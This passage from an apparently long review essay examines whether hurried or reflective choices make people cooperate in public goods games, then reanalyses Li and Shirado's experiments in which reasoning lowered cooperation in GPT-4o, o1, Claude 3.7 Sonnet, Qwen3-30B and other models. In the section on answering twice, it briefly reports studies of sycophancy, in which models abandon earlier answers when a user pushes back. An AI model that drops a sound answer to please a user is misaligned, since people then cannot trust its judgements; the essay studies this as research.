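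A rough calculation shows how large an effect noncompliance could hide. The instruction to hurry raised the share of students who answered within ten seconds by 26.6 points, from 7.5 to 34.1 percent. If it affected giving only through those additional quick answers, its effect on the students who gave them is the overall difference divided by 0.266. The best estimate of that effect is about −1.4 points. Even the top of the confidence interval for the overall difference, 1.86, implies an effect of only about 7 points, well short of 10.37. Bouwmeester and colleagues also argue that if hurry caused those who obeyed to give more, it must have caused those who didn't to give less, and nobody has offered a good reason why it would.

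### The case for the effect

In *Rand et al. reply* (2013), Rand, Greene and Nowak disputed that exclusions had produced their result. They re-analysed Studies 6 and 7 as their critics had proposed. With all participants included, neither study showed a significant effect alone, but the two combined did. The reply also cited an aggregate of 15 studies, with 6,910 decisions, that showed a positive effect of time pressure.

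Their other main defence was that many participants had played such games before. By April 2013 the median Mechanical Turk worker in the United States reported having taken part in ten public goods games. Over the same period the effect faded and then disappeared in Rand's own studies on the platform, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts if workers were learning that cooperation doesn't pay there. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester found it odd that a lifetime's habit would give way after a single laboratory session, which was enough for a participant to count as experienced. They also objected to a reviewer's suggestion that participants might have lied about being new to such games, because no result could refute the hypothesis if people were assumed to be honest when the effect appeared and lying when it didn't.

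The 2017 replication is the better test of this defence because it was much larger. Among the 2,000 students who had never done anything similar, time pressure lowered giving by 2.19 points. Trust in other people, which Rand had proposed as another condition for the effect, made no detectable difference either.

Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that time pressure raised contributions when the instructions presented the game as a competition, but not under the standard wording. They took the first result as evidence that people's intuitions favour cooperation itself rather than compliance with a norm, since presenting a game as a competition does little to encourage cooperation. But the effect originally appeared under the standard wording, so the experiment also failed to replicate it.

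Rand's 2016 meta-analysis combined 51 published and unpublished studies with 15,850 participants in total. It covered several ways of encouraging intuition, including time pressure, and found a positive link between intuition and cooperation in games where free riding always pays most. Two standard tests found no sign that researchers had withheld unfavourable results. The time-pressure studies on their own give much weaker support. As Bouwmeester and colleagues note, time pressure raised cooperation by 4.3 points among people who kept to the limit and by 1.3 points when the analysis included everyone. An effect of 1.3 points lies inside the confidence interval of the 2017 replication, but it would be far too small to support the claim that people are spontaneously generous and greedy on reflection.

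Later meta-analyses haven't settled the matter. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues, 2026) cites two, by Kvarven and colleagues (2020, 2026), among work that finds mixed results, which vary with the type of social behaviour, the method of inducing intuition and the incentives.

Some later experiments gave people incentives to obey the time limits. According to D'Ecclesiis and colleagues, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2020) did this in public goods games and found no average effect of time pressure on cooperation. They did find suggestive evidence that the effect depended on people's social preferences and on how they felt about uncertainty over what others would do. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021) describes two preregistered studies with 3,653 people that also used such incentives. Some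 participants could put up to 10 tokens into a shared pot, while others could withdraw up to 10 from a pot that already held 40, which is the same game in a different form. The researchers concluded that social heuristics are weak and that people's intuitions are selfish.

### Fast choices may just be easy ones

The correlational studies have a separate weakness. People decide quickly when one option seems clearly better and slowly when the options seem close, so a fast choice may be easy rather than intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues made this objection in 2015 and showed that a link between speed and generosity can depend on how easily people can tell the options apart.

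The weight on others, *w*, makes the objection precise. In the 2012 game, as in Li and Shirado's, each dollar contributed is worth 1.5*w* − 0.5 dollars to the giver. A generous player with *w* = 1 gains a dollar of value from each dollar given, while a selfish player with *w* = 0 loses 50 cents. The generous player therefore has the clearer choice and should decide sooner, even if neither acts on impulse. If the experimenter multiplied the pot by 1.2 instead of 2, the generous player would gain only 20 cents per dollar given and the selfish player would lose 70 cents, so the selfish player should decide sooner. An experimenter who took speed as a sign of intuition would conclude that people are naturally generous from the first game and naturally selfish from the second.

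Psychologists often describe such decisions with *sequential-sampling* models, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. Suppose evidence for contributing arrives at an average rate equal to its value, *G*, with random noise of unit variance, and that the person chooses once the balance reaches *a* in either direction. If the person starts with no leaning, then

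$$P(\text{contribute}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2aG}}, \qquad \text{average decision time} = \frac{a}{G}\tanh(aG)$$

Decisions take longest when *G* is near zero. The formula on the left is the logit rule from the previous section, with choice precision λ equal to 2*a*. A deadline makes people decide on less evidence, which lowers *a* and makes their choices noisier but leaves *w* unchanged.

People may also start with a leaning towards one option. Evidence can overcome it when they have plenty of time, but a deadline gives the leaning more influence. Chen and Krajbich (2018) tested this. Their participants chose between ways of dividing money with a partner, and some choices involved a large sacrifice, such as giving up $10 so that the partner received an extra $3. According to Ohio State University, participants sometimes had to choose within two seconds, sometimes had to wait at least ten, and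 sometimes chose at their own pace. The researchers fitted a model to the self-paced choices and used it to predict the others. Time pressure amplified people's existing leanings, making selfish people more selfish and generous people more generous.

If that is right, the average effect of time pressure depends on who is in the sample, and it can be positive, negative or near zero. Published results do vary in this way. In *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) had 837 people choose either under extreme time pressure or after a forced pause. Those under time pressure were significantly more selfish, though the difference explained only about 2 percent of the variation in cooperation. The same held for the 119 people who had no experience of such studies. In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, Teoh and colleagues (2020) pushed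 people to decide in under a second on average. Generous choices fell from 41.1 to 36.5 percent, but neither of two replication studies found the same drop. They argue that time pressure changes which facts about a choice people attend to, and that people differ in what they look at first.

These limits are much tighter than the ten seconds allowed in the 2012 design, in which students who met the deadline typically took seven or eight seconds. It is doubtful that eight seconds on a single question counts as intuition. Bouwmeester and colleagues call the ten-second boundary arbitrary and recommend that future tests find other ways to induce intuition.

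### Giving by mistake

Many players misread the payoffs, and they may contribute because contributing looks profitable. After the first experiment by Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, participants were asked to work out what each player would earn if all four put in 10 of their 40 cents. The answer is 50 cents, made up of 30 kept and 20 from the pot. Only 10 percent got it right. Another 33 percent answered 20 cents, forgetting the money each player had kept, and 47 percent gave another wrong answer.

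The 2017 replication used simpler questions, which asked what contribution would earn the most for the player and for the group. About three in ten students did not identify the contribution that would earn them the most, although the instructions had already stated that "you personally lose money on contributing".

Time pressure could raise contributions without any generous impulse if it made people misread the rules more often. The pattern Recalde and colleagues found among fast and slow deciders fits this explanation. In the replication, however, time pressure hardly affected understanding, as about 70 percent of hurried students and 69 percent of delayed ones correctly answered the question about their own earnings. They answered after the game and without a deadline, so some hurried students may have worked out the rules only after choosing.

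Confusion can also hide an effect. People who mistakenly believe that contributing is profitable will contribute as readily after thinking as before, so including many of them in a sample dilutes any effect that reflection has on the others.

Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games*, tested whether time pressure confuses people and whether it affects confused and clear-headed players differently. They found no sign that pressure distorts results by confusing people. But it did affect the two kinds of player differently, and it lowered average contributions among those whose giving they could confidently call cooperative. They concluded that deliberation, not intuition, drives cooperation. Among the replication's 2,304 students who understood the payoffs, the difference was only −0.64 points, which has the same sign but is indistinguishable from zero. Neither result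 supports the idea that time pressure makes people who understand the game more generous.

### When giving is intuitive

Since the average effect of time pressure is close to zero, researchers have recently studied who gives intuitively and under what conditions. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues build on a 2021 study by Pancotto and Righi, who used a short test of questions with tempting wrong answers to measure how reflective people were, and a guessing game to sort them into strategic and naive players. More reflective people were more generous if they were naive players but less generous if they were strategic ones. A study that pooled the two groups could easily have found no relationship between reflection and generosity.

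D'Ecclesiis and colleagues suspected that the difference comes from *perspective taking*, the tendency to see a situation from another person's point of view. They had 652 people choose one of three ways to divide 96 points among themselves and three strangers. The most selfish option gave the chooser 30 points and the most equal gave 24, with the rest going to the strangers. The total was fixed, so no option was more efficient than another, and the strangers made no decisions, so choosers didn't have to guess what anyone else would do.

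Among people high in perspective taking, those who took longer chose slightly less generous divisions. Among people low in it, those who took longer chose more generous ones, but this relation was not statistically significant. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues suggest that people who readily picture how a choice affects others think of that effect first and notice their own cost on further thought, while people who don't may need the extra time to consider others at all. Scores on the reflection test showed no such pattern. The tendency to feel concern for others, as distinct from seeing their viewpoint, altered the relation in the opposite direction.

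The study measured response times without controlling them, so the objection about easy and hard choices applies here too. A person who takes others' perspectives may also care more about them, find the equal division obviously right and so choose it quickly. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues accept that response time is an imperfect sign of how someone reached a decision. The stakes were also tiny, since choosing the most equal division over the most selfish one cost €0.18.

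### Which faults carry over to language models

Participants could answer after the deadline, which was the worst fault of the human experiments. A model with reasoning turned off can't do this, so every trial gets the treatment the experimenter assigned to it. The human time limit also began only when the decision screen appeared, so participants could make up their minds earlier, while reading the rules, whereas a model with reasoning off writes nothing before its answer.

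The other ways of controlling reasoning can bring the compliance problem back, since effort settings are only approximate and a hard limit on output leaves some trials without an answer. Asking again whenever a model writes the wrong number of reasoning steps, as Li and Shirado did with GPT-4o, keeps only the replies that complied. The risk of bias is smaller than it was with people, because all the replies come from one model rather than from quick and slow individuals, but replies that comply may still differ from those that don't. Researchers can guard against this as the 2017 replication did, by comparing trials according to the assigned setting, keeping all of them, and reporting how many produced no answer.

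Sorting trials by how much the model wrote would repeat the error of the correlational studies. A model may write more when the options seem close, so a link between long reasoning and low giving could reflect the difficulty of the choice. The number of reasoning tokens is useful for checking that an effort setting worked, but it is a poor substitute for varying the setting.

The 2017 script told one group to decide "as quickly as possible" and the other to "carefully consider" the decision. Those words may affect a choice in ways other than changing how long people take, for instance by hinting that the obvious answer is wrong. Prompts that ask a language model to reason have the same problem.

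Experience with the game is harder to control for in language models. Their training data very probably includes descriptions of the public goods game, along with the standard advice to free ride, so researchers cannot recruit a model that is new to it. The model has the same knowledge at every effort setting, so this knowledge can explain a difference between settings only if reasoning makes the model more likely to use it, which seems quite possible. A model that recalls the textbook answer only when it reasons would show the same pattern as a person whose cooperative habit gives way to reflection.

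Confusion may be a bigger problem for models than it was for people. Hurried and delayed students understood the game about equally well, so misunderstanding could not explain much of any difference between them. Reasoning often improves a model's understanding of a problem, so it matters more for models to have their comprehension checked at each effort setting, on the same prompts as the choices.

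## GPT-4o told to reason in steps before choosing

In their first experiment, Li and Shirado varied how much GPT-4o reasoned by changing only its instructions. GPT-4o does not reason at length unless a prompt asks it to. Li and Shirado published the work in November 2025, after an earlier preprint. The preprint reports the same results for this experiment but also contains some details of the method that affect how to interpret them.

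### The instructions

Each trial began with a request to read the instructions carefully and answer the question, followed by the four-player game, in which Option A was to contribute the points and Option B was to keep them. The prompt described everything else, including "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction", as uncertain. Li and Shirado ran 100 trials in each condition with default sampling settings.

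To add reasoning, Li and Shirado required GPT-4o to reply in JSON with a list of a fixed number of reasoning steps, followed by a conclusion naming the chosen option. They changed the number of steps between conditions and asked again whenever the list had the wrong length. They treat the number of steps as a rough measure of how much GPT-4o deliberated, not how well it reasoned.

In a separate condition testing reconsideration, GPT-4o first answered in the usual way. Li and Shirado kept that answer in the conversation and added an instruction, which their preprint gives in full: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Outside the step-count conditions, GPT-4o replied in plain text, so it could respond to this instruction with only the name of an option, and the condition may have involved no written reasoning.

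The difference in format is a small weakness. If the default trials also used plain text, the first comparison changed the reply format as well as the amount of reasoning. Asking for a JSON reply with only one step would separate the two effects. Comparisons between longer and shorter lists don't have this problem.

### The results

| Condition | Trials in which GPT-4o contributed | 95 percent confidence interval |
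|---|---|---|
| Default | 96% | 90–98% |
| Five or six reasoning steps | about 37% | 28–47% |
| 15 reasoning steps | 33% | 25–43% |
| Asked to reconsider | about 41% | 32–51% |

Li and Shirado state the rates for the default and for 15 steps. For five or six steps and for reconsideration, they give only the size of the fall, roughly 60 percent and 57.7 percent respectively. The second figure is presumably a proportional fall, which leaves a rate of about 41 percent, because 100 trials cannot produce a fall of 57.7 percentage points. The intervals in the table come from applying a standard formula to 100 trials.

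Both methods lowered contributions by far more than chance would explain. Most of the drop came by five or six steps, and the contribution rate at that point was close enough to the rate at 15 steps that the difference could be chance. All 100 trials in a condition used the same prompt, so the intervals measure only how much GPT-4o varied on that prompt, not how much the result would change with different wording.

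The rate falls from above 50 percent to below it, so more precise choices with fixed aims cannot explain the fall alone. If choice precision stayed at 0.05 and only the weight on others changed, that weight would have to fall from about 0.76 to about 0.24, which is below this game's threshold of one third.

The evidence for a crossing is weaker in the reconsideration condition, where the interval just includes 50 percent. A player that chooses at random contributes half the time, so GPT-4o might only have become less consistent when asked to answer again.

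Contributions levelled off at about a third. If each extra step made GPT-4o better at pursuing its own payoff, the rate should have kept falling towards zero. Perhaps GPT-4o settled on self-interest in some trials and on the group's benefit in others, and further steps rarely changed its aim. Li and Shirado released their data, so other researchers can test this by sorting the chains of reasoning according to the aim they mention.

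### Where the selfish aim came from

Li and Shirado list the steps GPT-4o took in one five-step trial. It clarified the objective, analysed what would happen if it cooperated, analysed what would happen if it defected, compared the outcomes, and considered uncertainty and its own interest. The three middle steps are strategic calculation. The prompt had given no objective, so GPT-4o had to supply one in the first step.

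The published paper gives the last step as "maximizing self-interest", while the preprint has "ensure self-interest". The two lists otherwise match closely, so both are probably paraphrases of the same reply, and the exact words are poor evidence. A single trial is also not enough to tell how often GPT-4o adopted a selfish aim. Still, the reply suggests a plausible mechanism. To write out an analysis of a game, a model has to decide what counts as a good outcome, and most textbook analyses of this game assume that each player wants the most for itself.

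Experimenters could test this by stating the aim in the prompt at every number of steps, instructing GPT-4o to earn as many points as it can either for itself or for the group. If reasoning lowers contributions only by supplying a selfish aim, GPT-4o should contribute in nearly every trial under the group aim, even with 15 steps. If contributions still fell, reasoning would be weakening a stated aim. Li and Shirado note in the preprint that language models can choose cooperative options when a prompt specifies social preferences, which gives some reason to expect that GPT-4o would keep contributing under the group aim.

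The middle steps could also have corrected a misreading of the payoffs, which comprehension questions at each number of steps would reveal.

Since the prompt leaves future interaction uncertain, GPT-4o might also have contributed in the hope of a return in later rounds, then decided when reasoning in steps that another round was unlikely. Foster avoided this problem in his matching pennies experiments by telling models that the decision was a one-time choice and that they would not meet the other participant again. Adding these statements to the public goods prompt would remove the strategic reason to contribute. If GPT-4o still contributed in about 96 percent of trials by default, hope of a later return could not be the main reason.

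### The cooperative choice was always Option A

The cooperative choice always had the label A and came first. A model that tends to pick the first option, or the letter A, would look generous. If reasoning made it base its choice on the payoffs instead, it would switch to Option B without any change in its cooperative disposition. Li and Shirado acknowledge in the published version that position could bias the answers, and recommend that future studies randomise the order.

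Foster found this kind of switch in a recent model, Gemma 4. In one version of his game, one action could win $400, while the other could win at most $200. When Gemma 4 answered immediately, it chose whichever action was listed first in every trial. It would therefore have chosen the $400 action 100 percent of the time if that action were always listed first, and 0 percent if it were always listed second. With reasoning on, it chose the $400 action almost every time in either position.

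Reasoning doesn't always remove the effect of order. When Foster made the two actions equally attractive, all six of his models chose the first one in at least 96 percent of their replies in the same role, even after reasoning. This matters for the public goods game because a player whose weight on others is close to one third is nearly indifferent between contributing and keeping.

Other studies have found similar biases. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports that open models are consistently biased towards particular action letters, which partly explains why they miss the choice with the highest payoff. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) found that the small open model Llama-3-8B tended to choose A more often when the prompt listed it first.

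GPT-4o's other answers suggest that it had no general preference for Option A. In one of Li and Shirado's punishment games, Option A meant giving up points to take points from a partner who had given nothing, and GPT-4o chose it in 13 of 100 trials. It also split its points equally in nearly every dictator game, where it named an amount instead of choosing between labelled options. The order of the options alone is therefore unlikely to explain a contribution rate of 96 percent, but it could have raised the rate, and the experiment cannot measure by how much.

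Fixing this would not have required more trials. Swapping the letters and swapping the order gives four versions of the prompt, and running 25 trials of each would have kept the total at 100 per condition. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) had already included swapped labels and a version with the selfish option first, alongside conditions with and without written explanations, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game. Studies still often omit these controls. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always uses the actions A and B in that order in its main experiment, and leaves the effect of this as an unresolved question.

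### What happens when a model answers twice

The reconsideration condition lacks an important baseline. Language models often change their answers when asked again, even without new information. GPT-4o's first answer was almost always to contribute, so nearly any change would have counted as a fall in cooperation.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-4o changes its answers when asked again. They gave five copies of the model the same multiple-choice questions and selected those on which the copies disagreed. When the copies reconsidered these questions without seeing each other's answers, they changed 37 percent of their answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when neutrally asked to answer again and 16.7 percent, nearly twice as many, when explicitly asked to reconsider.

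These rates are too low to account for the whole drop in contributions. If GPT-4o had changed 16.7 percent of its choices in the public goods game, regardless of its first answer, its contribution rate would have fallen from 96 to about 81 percent. Changing 37 percent would have lowered it to about 62 percent. Li and Shirado found a contribution rate of about 41 percent, so GPT-4o abandoned more than half of its cooperative answers. Unlike exam questions, this game has no correct answers, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

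GPT-4o's initial consistency makes the size of the drop more surprising. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven newer models on short moral scenarios. It replayed each question with an answer the model had already given, added a line in which the user pushed back, and asked for a verdict again. It measured the effect of that line as the difference from an otherwise identical replay without the pushback. Across ten of the models, a mild challenge had an effect 36.5 percentage points larger on questions where the model's own earlier answers were clearly divided than on those where they had all agreed. GPT-4o's choices in the public goods game were much closer to unanimous.

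A similar control would make Li and Shirado's reconsideration test more informative. After its first answer, the model would be asked to reflect in half the trials and simply to answer again in the other half. The difference would measure the effect of the request to reflect, including any effect of the words "consider the outcomes", which direct attention to payoffs and away from a rule such as "cooperate when possible".

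Experimenters could also put Option B in the conversation as GPT-4o's first answer. The model should then keep Option B more often after the request to reflect than after the plain request if reflection makes it more selfish, and less often if reflection mainly encourages it to change its mind. The plain request is also needed here because Huang and Zhang found that most models readily abandoned an answer they rarely gave, almost regardless of what the user said next.

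Their work also suggests a control for the step-count conditions. When they put a written justification before the model's verdict in the replayed conversation, the model held to its verdict slightly better under pressure. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, had much of the same effect. An experimenter could therefore ask GPT-4o for 15 steps that only restate the rules before it chooses. If contributions fell as much as they did with real analysis, writing a long reply would explain the drop better than the reasoning in it.

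### Li and Shirado's explanation

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning consistently makes GPT-4o less cooperative. They compare this with experiments in which people gave on impulse and held back on reflection, a pattern that later replications mostly failed to find.

In the preprint, Li and Shirado suggest that GPT-4o gives freely by default because developers train such models with human feedback, which rewards helpful and cooperative answers. They compare this to the way children learn social norms. They trace its greed when reasoning to the origins of reasoning techniques, including programs that beat professional poker players. Because one poker player's gain is another's loss, models that use these techniques may approach cooperative problems as contests. In the published version, they focus on the benchmarks used to develop reasoning models and argue that many of these, such as board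 games and exams, reward outperforming others.

This account fits the first experiment poorly. GPT-4o had the same weights in every condition, so the competitive training of later reasoning models could not have caused its contributions to fall. At most, GPT-4o could have learned from its own training data to treat step-by-step analysis as a way of winning. Exams are not zero-sum either, since one candidate's correct answer takes nothing from another. The suggestion about human feedback is more plausible because it could explain why GPT-4o contributes by default before it has analysed the payoffs, but the experiment doesn't test it.

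In a harmony game, only a player who wants to outscore the others has a reason to keep its points, so the game would directly test the idea of a competitive mindset. If GPT-4o contributed less there after 15 steps of reasoning, that would be good evidence for Li and Shirado's explanation. If it contributed more, its behaviour in the original game would look more like ordinary self-interest.

The figures are for a model from 2024. Affonso, who randomised the option labels, found that cooperation varied widely between OpenAI's models, so a newer one may start far from 96 percent cooperation. Many newer models also reason before they write anything, so asking them for a list of steps would add to reasoning they had already done.

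## Reasoning models compared with their siblings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared with itself

Asking GPT-4o for a list of reasoning steps changed its instructions as well as its reasoning. In their second experiment, Li and Shirado kept the prompts the same and compared ten models from five families on six games, with 100 trials per game. Each family had one model that answered directly and one that reasoned first. The preprint reports average response times of 25.9 seconds for OpenAI's o1 and 1.9 seconds for GPT-4o, so those two differed in how much they reasoned.

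Only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B pairs are same-weights comparisons. In the other three, the developer released the reasoning model separately.

The table gives contributions and cooperative choices per 100 trials, and the average dictator gift out of 100 points. The first number in each cell is for the model without reasoning.

| Pair | Same weights? | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator gift |
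|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | No | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 49.6 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash-Thinking | No | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | No | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | Yes | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | 41.0 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | Yes | 64 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 50.0 → 9.9 |

Contributions to the shared pot fell by 76 between GPT-4o and o1, but by only 6 after turning on thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which kept the same weights. Claude's small drop doesn't establish that o1's training caused most of the drop in the OpenAI pair, because reasoning at test time has a much larger effect in some models. Turning on thinking in Qwen3-30B, also with the same weights, took its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from every trial to none. Reasoning at test time can therefore produce a drop at least as large as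 the one between GPT-4o and o1, though it doesn't do so in every model.

The GPT-4o results are another reason for caution. When Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to write 15 reasoning steps, its contribution rate fell to 33 percent, so prompted reasoning could account for 63 of the 76 points between GPT-4o and o1. The other 13 might come from o1's training, or just from its longer reasoning.

Claude's cooperation dropped so little in these two games that the statistical significance depends on the test. Li and Shirado used a z-test, which gives p-values just under 0.05 for both games. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.06 for the public goods game and 0.12 for the prisoner's dilemma. Across both games, Claude kept its points in 1 of 200 trials without thinking and 11 of 200 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. So thinking probably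 lowered Claude's cooperation a little. Claude may also have used few thinking tokens on such a short question, and counting them would show whether the small change reflects a stable disposition or very little thinking.

### Which pairs fit better calculation alone

Greater precision alone would push cooperation rates further from 50 percent. Only the DeepSeek pair fits this pattern in both dilemmas. V3's rates of 23 and 3 percent correspond to a weight on others of about 0.19 and a choice precision of about 0.056. If the weight stayed the same and the precision rose to 0.2, the rates would fall to about 1 percent and almost zero, close to R1's rates.

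Cooperation crosses 50 percent in the OpenAI, Google and Qwen pairs, so greater precision cannot explain the change unless something else was raising cooperation before the model reasoned. Qwen3-30B shows signs of this. Without thinking, it cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, although cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma requires a higher weight on others (one half rather than one third). A player who followed the payoffs would have cooperated more often in the public goods game. Qwen may have been applying a rule such as "cooperate with a partner", which thinking then overrode, and its underlying weight on others could have been low all along.

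Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in nearly every trial without thinking. If thinking made its choices more precise without changing its aims, as this account holds, it should have kept contributing about as often with thinking on, but it contributed slightly less often.

GPT-4o's 95 percent cooperation rate in a single round may not be typical of it either. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, and GPT-4o cooperated 42.9 percent of the time, less than Claude 3.5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Half of those partners followed a strategy designed to exploit the other player, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, the drop from GPT-4o to o1 is measured from a level of cooperation that GPT-4o reaches only in some settings.

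### Smaller gifts when there is little to calculate

Claude's average gift in the dictator game fell from 41.0 points with thinking off to 32.1 with it on, although better calculation should make little difference in this game. The drop is about eight times its standard error, so it is much better established than Claude's changes in the other two games.

Noise does not explain this drop well. If a player's best gift is 32 points and its errors are symmetric, its gifts will still average 32 unless the errors are large enough to hit the limits at 0 and 100. Claude's gifts without thinking had a standard deviation of 9.6 points, which is too small for that. With thinking, its gifts were both lower and more consistent, with a standard deviation of 5.4.

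The averages hide different kinds of change. GPT-4o nearly always split its points equally, but Li and Shirado report that o1 gave nothing in 16 percent of trials. If o1 split equally in the other 84 percent, its gifts would average 42.0 with a standard deviation of 18.3, which matches the reported figures exactly. So o1 almost certainly either split equally or gave nothing in each trial. Claude's figures look more like a mixture of two generous amounts. Without thinking, giving 50 points in just over half the trials and 30 in the rest would produce an average of 41 and a standard deviation of about 10. With thinking, giving 50 points in one trial in ten and 30 in the rest would come close to the reported figures. The published data would show whether Claude gave only these two amounts.

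The o1 result doesn't fit well with the idea that reasoning makes models selfish. A selfish dictator would give nothing, but o1 gave half in about 84 percent of trials, while cooperating in only 16 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. A player who wants equal shares but expects others to keep their points would behave this way, because a dictator can ensure an equal split alone. Abels and colleagues found a similar gap between dividing money and playing games in newer models. The two OpenAI models may therefore differ mainly in how they predict other players will act, or in whether they recognise a textbook game with a textbook answer.

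Qwen3-30B's results are much harder to explain through expectations about the other player, because the recipient makes no choice. Expectations could matter only through the vague possibility of future interaction that the prompt leaves open. Qwen gave exactly 50 points in all 100 trials without thinking and an average of 9.9 with thinking. The standard deviation of 19.2 in the thinking trials suggests that it gave nothing in most of them and half in about one in five.

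Even here, thinking could weaken a model's attachment to a norm of equal division without changing how much it values the partner's points. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) treats dictator gifts as obedience to that norm. A dictator who gives less than half feels discomfort, which depends on the size of the shortfall and on how strongly that person tends to follow rules. Experimenters could separate the two motives by tripling every point given. A dictator who cares about the partner's earnings should respond to the better exchange rate, while one who only follows a rule of giving half should not.

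### Paying to punish

Li and Shirado also tested whether models would give up points to punish others. In the ultimatum game, a partner divides 100 points, and the model states the smallest offer it would accept. If the offer is lower, both get nothing. In second-party punishment, the model has given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it can give up 6 points to remove 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, it can give up 6 points to punish someone who took points from another player.

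The table gives the smallest acceptable offer in points and the number of trials out of 100 in which the model punished.

| Pair | Ultimatum: smallest offer | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash-Thinking | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
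| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

Second-party punishment fell in every family. The other two measures fell in the OpenAI, Google and Qwen pairs but rose in the DeepSeek and Claude pairs. Li and Shirado conclude that the effect of reasoning on punishment may depend on how a developer implements reasoning.

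They count punishment as a contribution to the group because the punisher gives up points to enforce cooperative norms. But punishment is a poor measure of how much weight a model puts on others' points. Punishing takes 6 points from the model and 30 from its target, so a player with a fixed weight would punish only if that weight were below −0.2. Neither a selfish player nor one who counted everyone's points equally would punish. A drop in punishment could therefore come from more selfishness or from more concern for the target.

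The punishment games are a more useful test of pure self-interest. If reasoning led models to the choice that pays them most, then in a single-round game they would accept almost any offer and never pay to punish. But R1 paid to punish the taker in all 100 of its trials, though it never contributed to the shared pot, and it demanded more than twice as much as V3 in the ultimatum game. The prompt left future interaction uncertain, which might give R1 a strategic reason to look tough. That uncertainty also gave it a reason to contribute, however, and it didn't.

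Claude's results are also hard to describe as greed. With thinking on, it punished less often when it was the victim but still punished in every trial when someone else was. Its second-party punishment fell by 18 points, three times as much as its contributions did.

### Ten rounds in mixed groups

Free riding is a mistake in the long run if it makes partners stop contributing. In their third experiment, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every combination from all GPT-4o to all o1, and had each group play ten rounds of the public goods game. Each player received 100 new points each round and could see the results of earlier rounds. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models how many rounds they would play, partly to avoid a rush to defect at the end and partly because a model might recall published advice about repeated games.

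All-GPT-4o groups kept contributing at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups contributed about 20 percent of the time throughout. After ten rounds, the GPT-4o groups had earned 3,932 points on average and the o1 groups 740. These totals appear to leave out the points that players received at the start of each round. A group gains 100 points for every 100 that a member contributes, so it could gain at most 4,000 in ten rounds, and 740 corresponds to a contribution rate of 18.5 percent. With the starting points included, each GPT-4o player ended with about 1,980 points and each o1 player with about 1,190, so the o1 groups earned about 60 percent as much as the GPT-4o groups, a much smaller gap than in the published totals.

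In mixed groups, o1 gained at GPT-4o's expense. At first, GPT-4o contributed about 95 percent of the time and o1 about 20 percent. These rates give each player's expected first-round earnings, including starting points.

| Number of o1 players | Each GPT-4o player | Each o1 player | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 195 | – | 195 |
| 1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 176 |
| 2 | 120 | 195 | 157.5 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 139 |
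| 4 | – | 120 | 120 |

Replacing one GPT-4o player with o1 raises that player's expected earnings by 37.5 points and lowers each other player's by the same amount, whatever models the others are. If four people each sent a model to play for them in this round, their choice of model would have the same structure as the public goods game itself, because each would earn more by sending o1, but all four would earn less if they all sent o1 than if they all sent GPT-4o.

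The advantage shrank as play went on. When grouped with o1, GPT-4o contributed less over time, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 players. o1's contributions rose modestly when it was grouped with GPT-4o. In groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate started at 57.5 percent and ended below 50. Li and Shirado report that o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds, but that the group's total earnings fell with every additional o1 player.

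o1 responded to what the others did, so it is not an unconditional free rider. In a separate single-round test, it also contributed somewhat more when everyone started with more points. The simple model of choice does not predict this, because larger stakes should make a player who usually keeps its points even more likely to keep them.

It is less clear whether o1 calculated well over the ten rounds. Each player in an all-o1 group would have earned far more if all four had contributed, but one o1 player could not make the others contribute. Free riding on GPT-4o may have earned o1 a lot, because GPT-4o withdrew its contributions only gradually. The two models were also trained separately, so the pattern may not come from reasoning alone. A group that mixed Qwen3-30B players with thinking on and off would show how much of it does.

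### Later tests with a thinking switch

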